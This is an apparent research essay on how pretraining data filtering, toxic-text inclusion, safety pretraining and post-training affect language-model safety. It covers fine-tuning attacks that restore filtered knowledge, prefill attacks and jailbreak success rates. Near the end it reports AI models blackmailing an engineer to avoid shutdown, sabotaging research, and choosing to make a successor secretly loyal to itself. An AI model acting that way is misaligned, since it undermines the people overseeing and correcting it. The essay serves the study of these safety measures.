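Token filtering had a smaller advantage over document filtering in a later comparison. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical content from their models' training data, then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to train the models back to the unfiltered model's level. At 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal had taken nearly nine times as much training as undoing document filtering. Differences in model size and in how much text each filter removed may explain some of the gap between the two studies.

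Glarou and Jaggi's own method keeps some of the removed documents for use in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used these documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With this addition to document filtering, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only around one ten-thousandth of the text used for pretraining.

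All these numbers are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they measure something different. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one did, and some of that improvement probably comes from picking up the papers' style before learning many facts.

### What developers filter and what they disclose

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove actual information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than a stand-in. They built six classifiers and chose one that used a small fine-tuned model, because the most accurate one needed too much compute to run on a whole corpus. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other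 on unfiltered data.

The filtered model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had above chance. Its scores on harmless tests didn't fall significantly. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

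The team also used the most accurate classifier to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute. This slightly increased the model's dangerous knowledge, probably because the team had measured accuracy on AI-written documents, which differed from real web pages. An assessor who asks only for a filter's accuracy could therefore be badly misled. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would restore the knowledge, and the unfiltered model had so little of it that the experiment is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

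Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but outsiders can rarely judge it. O'Brien and colleagues found no company that had disclosed, by 2025, precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, and how it checked the result. Biology models are a partial exception. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on genomes, have said they left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

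Beam is a recent general model with 501 billion parameters that anyone can download. The safety filtering section of Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is one paragraph long. The company removed duplicates to limit memorisation, and removed or redacted personal data and "not safe for work" content. Reflection gives no amounts there, and it leaves filtering "tailored" to individual harms for the future.

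Beam correctly answered 52 percent of the text questions on a test of practical virology, on which human experts scored 21.1 percent. This suggests that Beam has a lot of the kind of knowledge that the *Deep Ignorance* filter was designed to remove. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score doesn't show that the model could help someone make a weapon. Reflection trained Beam to decline harmful requests, and in the company's own tests it refused or redirected 88.9 percent of them, but a user who has the weights can undo this with further training.

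Reflection argues that Beam adds little to the existing risk because other downloadable models contain as much dangerous knowledge. Two that Reflection tested did better than Beam on the same virology questions. The argument is reasonable for a single release, and filtering Beam alone would probably have achieved little. But every developer can make the same argument about its next model, so a content standard for downloadable models would have to cover all the strong ones to be of much use.

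### Ignorance in the three cases

The downloadable general model is the best candidate for filtering, because users can remove its other safeguards more easily than they can restore knowledge it never learned. With the other safeguards so weak, filtering is worth doing even though it is imperfect, and the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that it makes the model very little worse for ordinary users. These reasons don't depend on how critical the deployment is, and this model's deployment is not critical at all.

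Filtering would help the hospital's medication assistant much less, because its misuse potential is low, and could remove knowledge it needs. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list includes "elvitegravir", an HIV drug, and "immunosuppressive therapies", which transplant patients take. The strong filter discards any page with two listed terms, so it would discard a page about treating HIV in a kidney transplant patient that used both. The booster that patients take with elvitegravir can raise some transplant drugs to toxic levels, which is the kind of danger the assistant is meant to catch. The general tests would be unlikely to reveal the loss, because they have few questions about rare drug combinations.

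A narrower filter might keep that page, and the model might have learned about the interaction elsewhere. But a hospital that builds on a filtered model can't tell whether to worry unless the base model's developer documents what it removed. The hospital may also need to continue pretraining the model on some of the removed medical text.

Filtering makes almost no difference for the newsletter assistant, because its work doesn't require virology and its users have no particular reason to ask about it.

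The second half of the premise fails most clearly for services that work directly with the dangerous subject. A poison information centre has to recognise the effects of toxic substances, and a biodefence laboratory has to know which changes make a pathogen more dangerous. Both services are highly critical, since a wrong answer could kill people, and a strict content standard would harm their work more than the medication assistant's. Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt works for filtered models, but someone first has to know which document to look up, and a doctor who calls about unexplained symptoms doesn't yet know what the poison is.

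Such a service is better off with a complete model and tight control over who can use it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered version to the public and a full one to trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train the full version from scratch, because anyone who still has the removed data can add the knowledge back with fairly little compute. Anthropic warns that some knowledge with good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. In that case, the public version would either keep some dangerous knowledge or lose a good deal of ordinary science.

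A content standard for dangerous knowledge should therefore depend mainly on misuse potential and how much control the developer keeps over the model. If it scaled with criticality instead, it would be strictest for the poison centre and would not apply to the downloadable model.

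## Whether a model must read harmful text to recognise it

Abuse is harder to filter out of a model than virology, because a model can insult someone using words found in any novel. It also gives rise to the strongest objection to the third premise, which says that leaving material out of a corpus does no greater harm. The objection concerns toxic text, meaning text that is insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful, and it runs in steps:

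1. A model represents common ideas more clearly than rare ones, so a model that has seldom met abuse represents it poorly.
2. A model that represents abuse poorly is bad at detecting it in other people's messages.
3. Developers stop a model from being abusive by pushing it away from abuse, which is difficult if the model doesn't separate abuse clearly from other things.
4. A filtered model may therefore detect abuse less well than an unfiltered one, and may even be more abusive once the developers have finished with both.

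### What toxicity filters remove

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. Their corpora included C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They used Perspective, an automatic tool, to score each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, and removed documents that scored above a threshold.

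To measure toxic generation, the researchers gave each model prompts likely to draw out toxic text and scored its output with Perspective. To measure identification, they fine-tuned each model on the same labelled examples of offensive and hateful messages, then tested it on new ones. Because the fine-tuning was identical, any consistent difference had to come from pretraining. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

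| Documents removed | Share of corpus kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation and lowered identification scores by only 5 percent on average, but most of that loss came from two of the four identification tests. Those two consist of messages written to fool a classifier, and their scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on the other two each fell by less than two points. People who harass others online also try to get past classifiers, so I would give the adversarial tests more weight when judging a system meant to catch them.

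Having less text to learn from might make a model worse at everything, but it can't fully explain the decline in identification. The strictest filter discarded 39 percent of the corpus. Longpre and colleagues also tried a quality filter, which keeps text resembling Wikipedia and books. At its strictest it discarded 54 percent of C4, yet identification improved by 1.8 percent.

The same quality filter raised toxic generation by 9.6 percent. Well-edited text can still be toxic, and books were the most toxic category in the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources. When the researchers left books out, toxicity identification fell by 1.3 percent and toxic generation by 6.2 percent. Leaving out the general web crawl lowered identification by 1.9 percent and generation by 2.1 percent. Leaving out PubMed changed each by only 0.2 percent, so a model apparently learns very little about abuse from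 medical papers. A developer who kept only professional text would lose most of the material that teaches a model about abuse.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to preserve toxicity identification during pretraining and curb toxic output afterwards. This is sensible for a model that will moderate a forum. The newsletter assistant never has to identify abuse, so losing some of that ability to a filter seems acceptable. For the medication assistant, the reason for caution is different. The filters that removed documents scoring above 0.5 and 0.3 lowered scores on biomedical questions by 3.3 and 2.5 percent respectively. Those scores varied considerably between filters, but a tool that penalises explicit language could plausibly discard frank writing about bodies and illness.

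### How rare ideas become entangled

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose a mechanism for the objection's first and third steps. A neural network seems to store many ideas, or features, as directions in the space of its internal activations. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another, and some have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature j:

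E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every j other than i

Each v is an arrow of length 1, so the product of two is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Three arrows spread evenly around a circle are 120 degrees apart, so each has an entanglement of 0.5.

Suppose the directions for abuse and for frank talk about the body have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in some model. A developer who pushes the model's activations 10 units away from abuse would also push them 8 units away from frank talk about the body, which a hospital couldn't accept in a medication assistant.

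The team first trained a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions. For N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. They made some features rare in the training data, then gradually added more examples of them. The rare features were the most entangled at first, but their entanglement dropped to roughly the level of the others, about 0.8.

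They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small but real language model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5. Every version got the same amount of clean text, so none could do worse for lack of it. As the share of 4chan text rose, general ability barely changed, and the models became steadily better at identifying toxic passages.

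The team trained a probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts that carry information between words. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a head's activations to distinguish toxic from harmless text. With 25 percent 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). That gain is small, but more of the heads had very accurate probes, and a developer would use those heads to steer the model.

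### Steering a model that has read 4chan

Steering here means shifting the activations of the 30 best heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan text. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts, and their scores rate the toxicity of the model's output from 0 to 100. Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

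| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

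Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. When both were weakly steered, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests, and the steering hardly worsened its predictions. This is the best evidence for the objection's last step.

The most striking figures, from strong steering, are less useful than they look because the model also became much worse at language in general. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the probability it typically gives to the correct next token fell by nearly half. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, because their general language ability declined by about the same amount. The 4chan model was far less toxic on Toxigen and slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

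Steered models were least toxic with 10 percent 4chan text. Above that share their toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's. When Li and colleagues instead trained the models to prefer the better of two answers, toxicity on Toxigen fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 26.9 with 15 percent, then rose to 29.3 with 20 percent. Training on good answers alone gained less than two points at any share. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

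In a test with 200 prompts designed to break the models' safeguards, strong steering cut the attack success rate to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model. With so few prompts, that gap could easily be due to chance.

All of this assumes the steering stays on. Users of the downloadable model can switch it off, which leaves them with the more toxic of the two models. So the case for including abusive text is weakest for the model its developer controls least.

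#### Larger models and larger corpora

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on a large model, where the effect might be smaller. One reason is that a large model has more dimensions in which to keep a rare idea separate. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the highest entanglement can be no lower than about 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. This limit is 0.03 for 1,024 dimensions, the width of Olmo-1B, and 0.01 for 10,000. A real model's highest entanglement may still be well above the limit, as the toy model's was.

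The other reason is that current corpora are so large that a small share of toxic text is still a large amount. If a filter cut toxic text to 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens, 5.5 billion toxic tokens would remain, which is about as much 4chan text as Li and colleagues added to their most toxic mixture. Whether that would be enough depends on whether a model needs a certain share of toxic text or a certain amount. Their experiment can't settle this because the share and the amount rose together.

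The closest test from 2026 is Rathi and Radford's work on medical text. They trained probes to tell medical words from other words. The probes did only slightly worse in models trained on filtered data than in models trained on unfiltered data, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits the idea that size helps, although unfamiliar medical words are easier to spot than familiar words used abusively.

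The evidence also covers only one style of abuse, of which 4chan is an extreme example, and the results might not hold for polite contempt or quiet threats. Both teams relied on Perspective to rate their models' output, and it sometimes labels neutral text as toxic. The detection results are more trustworthy in this respect, because Li and colleagues checked theirs against human judgements.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

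Developers can train a model on harmful text accompanied by some guidance, instead of leaving the text raw or removing it all. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this in *Safety Pretraining*. They used automatic classifiers to rate web pages for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5, and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the text.

The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Every model went through the same post-training, which included training to refuse harmful requests. Before testing, they fine-tuned each model on harmless school mathematics problems, because such fine-tuning is known to weaken refusals. From the third row on, each row of the table adds something to the row above.

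| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus pages rated 1 to 3, rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusing, based on pages rated 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags on unsafe text | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model answer harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They may be right, but the two models compared were small and differed by only five points. Keeping only pages rated 0 probably also removes a lot of ordinary writing about war, crime and illness, so a more moderate filter might not have had this effect.

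The improvements further down the table are larger and easier to believe. A language model did the rewriting, for example turning a web page that displayed a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The team tagged unsafe passages by scattering a special marker through them, amounting to 5 percent of their length. As the finished model writes, a search program can look one step ahead and drop the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. When the team added the tags only after pretraining, the attack success rate was about 30 percent. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that this kind of search is safest when such measures start at the beginning of pretraining.

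A hospital that used one of these models as supplied might never notice the difference, because they all had attack success rates near zero straight after post-training. But the medication assistant's developers plan to fine-tune it on corrected orders. In the same test, harmless training of this kind weakened the safeguards of the model trained on raw text almost fourfold, but barely changed those of the specially pretrained model.

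These results alter the objection because every gain before the tags came from adding rewritten or invented text. The models therefore needed exposure to the subject, which they got without the original abuse. The final version, which was the most successful, restored the original text with tags as warnings. A content standard that banned harmful text would rule that version out, while one that required developers to label the text would allow it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a related paper on adding stories about how AI systems behave, also finds no obvious need to filter the rest of the corpus.

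However, rewriting removes language that a detector needs to learn. A hate-speech classifier has to recognise how people who celebrated lynchings wrote about them, and the conversation between parent and child contains none of that language. Invented abuse doesn't fully replace it either. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) compares models trained to turn insulting messages into polite ones. Those trained on AI-written insults did worse than one trained on real messages. The real messages contained 390 different insults, while the AI-written ones kept repeating the same few.

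### Unsafe pictures from safe training images

An experiment with image generators suggests that even perfect filtering would not make a model harmless. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same model on up to about 8 million pictures, varying the share that was unsafe (nudity, violence, hate, self-harm and other categories). They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 90% of them intended to produce something unsafe, and used an automatic classifier to judge the results.

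With no unsafe training images, 16.6 percent of the generated pictures were unsafe. The figure was 20.6 percent when 1.2 percent of the training images were unsafe, and 26.4 percent when 9.6 percent were. On harmless prompts, every version produced about 1 percent unsafe pictures, which is roughly the classifier's error rate.

To test whether the filter had simply missed some unsafe images, the team retrained the model using only pictures that four separate classifiers all rated safe, and 13.6 percent of its output was still unsafe. The team attributes this to the model combining safe elements into unsafe pictures. For example, a model that can draw a knife, a person and red liquid can presumably draw a stabbing without having been trained on pictures of one.

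Part of the remainder came from the component that interprets the prompt, which other developers had trained on their own data. Replacing it with one trained to avoid unsafe content lowered the figure from 16.6 to 9.6 percent. So the model trained on "no" unsafe images may still have learned about unsafe subjects from elsewhere.

This study counts against the first half of the premise, that omitted material can't do harm, but it doesn't support the objection to the second half. Each step of filtering made the image model safer without measurably reducing picture quality. Fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the cleanest model's unsafe output by 8.7 points, the largest rise among models trained on a similar number of images, but that model was still the safest of them. The researchers didn't test whether a model could recognise unsafe pictures, so the results don't bear on the objection's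 claim about detection.

Unsafe output correlated closely with the share of unsafe training images for nudity and sexual content, but hardly at all for hate and self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the first two require knowing what something looks like, whereas hate depends on how the viewer interprets a scene.

### Knowledge and propensity

That difference resembles the one between knowledge and propensity, which O'Brien and colleagues propose to explain why filtering worked so well for them and so poorly for Maini's team. Knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove it. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. It requires no rare facts, and a model can piece it together from almost any text about people.

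They tested the second half of this idea on two of Maini's models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. In one attack, they filled the prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, so that the model would continue the pattern. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to this attack on average. In another, they fine-tuned each model on 3,900 harmful requests with obedient answers, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well.

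The proposal fits most of the evidence, but this test is not independent support for it. The idea came partly from Maini's results, and O'Brien and colleagues tested it on models from the same project. They also warn against assuming that findings from models with 1.7 billion parameters apply to the largest ones. Longpre's filters are also a partial exception, because they halved toxic generation, and toxicity is a propensity. Perhaps filtering makes abusive output less likely when nobody is trying to provoke it, but gives little protection against someone who is.

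### Self-harm, fraud and child protection

The distinction hardly covers recognition, which is the whole purpose of many critical systems. To recognise abuse, a model needs some knowledge, such as current slang, and a sense of what ordinary words mean in a particular setting.

Suppose the hospital adds a program that reads patients' messages and alerts a nurse to signs of suicide risk. Filtering could keep many details of suicide methods out of the model, because they are precise knowledge. Encouraging a desperate person takes no special knowledge, so the hospital would have to prevent that by other means. To recognise the risk, the model has to have learned how suicidal people write, and much of that writing is on forums that a rule against self-harm material would exclude. A patient might write "I've found someone to take the cat", which contains no word that a filter would look for. If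 20 messages a day show a real risk and a stricter filter lowers the share the program catches from 90 to 85 percent, the program misses one more of those messages every day.

Filtering does even less against fraud. "Mum, I've lost my phone, this is my new number" is a common way to begin a scam, and any model that can write a friendly message can write that one. To detect such messages, a bank needs real examples, especially recent ones, because the scripts keep changing. Later training can teach the model most of what it needs for this task. Longpre and colleagues found that models lost about 2.8 points on average for every year between their fine-tuning data and the test, but only 0.4 for every year between their pretraining data and the test. The bank would therefore gain more from updating its fine-tuning examples than from asking for a different pretraining corpus.

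A classifier that looks for adults grooming children online is the hardest case. Someone who asks a child "does your mum check your phone?" may be a groomer or a cousin planning a surprise party, and the classifier has to use the rest of the conversation to tell which. It needs real conversations to learn from, but few people would want those in the corpus of a general model that anyone can download. Friedrich and colleagues note that they could not legally train or test on images of abuse. For text, the best approach is probably for an organisation entitled to hold real conversations to train a general model further on them. Longpre's results suggest a limit to this, since fine-tuning on labelled examples didn't fully make up for what the filters had removed. The general model's training data should therefore include a wide range of text about how people manipulate and threaten one another,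 even if it includes no groomers' messages.

A content standard that became stricter with criticality would do the most damage to these systems, as with the poison information centre. A coverage standard would serve them better. It could require that a model for screening messages be trained on enough real examples of what it must find, with labels or commentary where possible.

Any such standard also depends on who decides what counts as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters for pretraining text with three classifiers that check the output of finished models. One test sentence described how people scrape a wart to see the tiny blood clots inside. All four filters kept it, but two of the classifiers labelled it unsafe and the third labelled it possibly sexual. The filters also kept an advertisement for cannabis sweets, which all three classifiers flagged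 to some degree. A developer who replaced the filters with the classifiers would remove both the advertisement and the sentence about warts.

Maini and colleagues propose that developers publish a "data safety report card" with every corpus, showing how the safety ratings are distributed and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear. A hospital or a child-protection charity could use this documentation standard to check whether a general model is likely to have been trained on the material it needs. The card would be more useful if it also showed how much of the harmful text carries a warning or an explanation, since adding these made more difference in Maini's experiments than removing the text.

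## How far post-training can change what pretraining taught

The fourth premise of the argument for scaling is that post-training can't do the same job as a tailored corpus. That job includes getting a model to decline harmful requests, be honest about mistakes and accept human control.

### Two views of post-training

On one view, post-training adds a thin layer of good conduct to what the model learned in pretraining. The main evidence is that this layer is easy to remove. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) cites experiments in which as few as ten harmful examples undid a model's refusals. It also cites evidence that post-training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A refusal typically begins with something like "I'm sorry", and the model produces the rest by ordinary prediction. If an attacker can make the answer begin with "Sure, here is", the model is likely to comply.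 One theory is that further training of any kind tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining data, because there is so much more of it.

On the other view, a base model can imitate nearly any character in its corpus, from a careful pharmacist to a con man, and post-training selects the one that users interact with. If developers select well, the rest of the corpus hardly matters. In everyday use, standard post-training makes models reliably refuse openly harmful requests, which supports this view.

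The two views lead to different predictions about models pretrained on different corpora and then given identical post-training. If the second view is right about how strong post-training is, the models should end up behaving alike.

### Good and bad examples of AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment of this kind. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter cut about 9 percent of the pretraining data to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents took forms such as research papers, news articles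 and film plots, and explained why the AI chose as it did.

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI itself. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning it goes against what the developers intend. In every scenario, the misaligned action offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

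The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. Guessing would give 50. The first two columns of figures cover the 2,671 scenarios similar to situations in the invented documents, and the last column covers the other 1,503. "At the end" means the team added the documents only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, and used about a tenth as many documents.

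| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Good examples at the end | 0.9 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Bad examples at the end | 73.5 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

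After identical post-training, the model pretrained with good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The difference was about as large in scenarios the documents didn't cover. So this post-training did not remove the effect of the pretraining corpus.

This post-training was a rather weak comparison, though, because its safety examples were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. A developer who worried about power-seeking would presumably include it in post-training. The team also tested Olmo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, which had its own developers' post-training and none of the invented documents. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the misaligned action only 7.7 percent of the time. Its pretraining differed too, so the result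 can't be attributed to post-training alone, but a model can evidently do well on this test without the invented documents.

Oddly, the model trained on bad examples throughout also ended up better than the ordinary one, at 21 percent. The team suggests the same mechanism as in the 4chan experiments, where bad behaviour was easier to suppress in a model that had trained on plenty of it. But the models trained on bad examples only late ended up worse than the ordinary one, whether the examples came during midtraining (42 percent) or after it (43 percent), and nobody has a good explanation for this. The team trained only one model of each kind because each run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so chance may account for some of the pattern. The ordinary base model's 45 percent is also close to guessing, so a model this small may not have understood the scenarios well.

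The good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49 percent to 45 percent when they appeared throughout training, and to 47 percent when they appeared late. Ordinary fiction with a kind AI added, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about the kinds of dilemma in the test.

### When safety data enters the corpus

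The bad examples had opposite effects depending on when in training the model saw them, so timing may matter as much as content. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tests this with the materials from Maini's experiments: harmful pages rewritten with context, examples of refusing and, in some models, warning tags. The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety materials at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Until then, the models trained only on pages rated safe.

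When the models generated text in the usual way, those trained on the safety materials starting after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining were the safest, both before and after post-training. The base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four. The differences were clearest after the team fine-tuned each model on harmless school mathematics, when starting the safety materials after 20 percent of pretraining gave the best results.

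When the model generated text with the search program that avoids warning tags, however, adding the safety materials from the very beginning was best at all three stages, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tags mean. But against attacks that append an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, models using the search program did better if the safety materials had entered after 20 or 60 percent. Without the search program, timing made no noticeable difference against those attacks.

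The team guesses that a delayed start helps because a model learns safety more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language and the world. The experiment can't confirm this, because a model that starts on the safety material earlier also sees more of it in total. But more material did not consistently make the models safer, so amount can't be the whole explanation. The reported ranges seem to reflect repeated sampling from the same models, not repeated pretraining, so the difference between starting at 20 and at 60 percent deserves little weight.

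Anyone writing a rule about when safety data must enter training would therefore need to know how the finished model will generate answers and which attacks it will face. The developer of a general base model that ends up in many products can't know either.

### Self-checks learned in pretraining

A fairer test of post-training would compare teaching a lesson in both pretraining and post-training with teaching it in post-training alone. *Beyond Safe Data* describes such a test. The team split 100 billion tokens of educational web pages into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage, a small classifier inserted a verdict, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. An unsafe verdict ended the document, which taught the model to stop there. One 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on this text and then on post-training examples with the same kind of verdicts. Another was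 trained on the verdicts only in post-training.

Both models learned to check their own answers, but the one that started learning this in pretraining caught 91 percent of unsafe answers, while the one that learned it only in post-training caught 80 percent. Out of 1,000 unsafe answers, the first would miss about 90 and the second about 200. The first also raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging roughly 50 harmless answers instead of 20. Fine-tuning on harmful examples soon removed the self-checking learned only in post-training, but not the self-checking learned in both stages. Harmless fine-tuning did little damage to either.

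This is the cleanest evidence for the premise, but the advantage of pretraining with verdicts may shrink in larger models. When the team repeated the experiment with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, pretraining with verdicts helped at every size, but models trained on verdicts only in post-training improved quickly as size increased. The team suggests that including verdicts only in the later part of pretraining might be enough for larger models.

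The protection also depends on who controls the model. In the main tests, the developer mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's fine-tuning data and made every answer open with the marker that starts a self-check. With both measures, the model answered 0 percent of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning and 7 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, it answered 21 percent and 80 percent. Users of a downloadable model can skip both measures. Judging by the filtered biology models, behaviour learned in pretraining seems much easier to remove than missing knowledge is to restore.

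A smaller experiment from the same team tested a task similar to the medication assistant's job. The researchers invented a set of drugs and their effects, then trained models with 135 million parameters on text about them. The models were allowed to say what a drug or a pair of drugs does, including that a pair causes heart failure, because a patient might need to know. They were supposed to refuse the reverse question, which drugs would give someone heart failure.

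Even after every text that answered a reverse question was removed, the model still answered 31 percent of the forbidden questions when an attacker supplied the first word of the reply, and 43 percent after harmless fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to answer them by reversing the permitted facts. Removing all mention of dangerous effects nearly eliminated the forbidden answers, but it also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 percent. With self-checks added, the model that still had the dangerous effects in its data answered 8 percent of the forbidden questions in the first test and 2 percent in the second, and its accuracy on safe questions was 75 percent. The medication assistant needs to know about dangerous effects, so its developers have to control how it uses that knowledge.

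### Post-training that carries over to new situations

The strongest evidence for post-training comes from Anthropic's Claude models, which are far more capable than any of these. In 2025 tests that used fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this behavior and carry over to other situations.

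Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The obvious first step, training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation, reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 percent.

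The most surprising result came from training examples that hardly resembled the test. In them, a user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely imitated the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

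Training a model on imitations of a test can also make the test less useful for predicting problems elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Buyers who train a model on imitations of their own acceptance test could be misled in the same way.

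Kutasov and colleagues also found signs of pretraining's influence. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and contained almost nothing about acting independently with software tools. They conclude that in situations this training didn't cover, the model did what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do, and that much of this suggested behaviour probably came from science fiction. In one test, misbehaviour rose considerably when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

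They therefore trained a base model further on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well, before any post-training. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail, but fiction still worked here, although it had largely failed in *Alignment Pretraining*. Larger models may be better at applying a story's lesson to a different situation.

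Anthropic's results don't fully support either view. Good post-training generalized well beyond its own examples, but one of the most useful methods was a late addition to the pretraining data.

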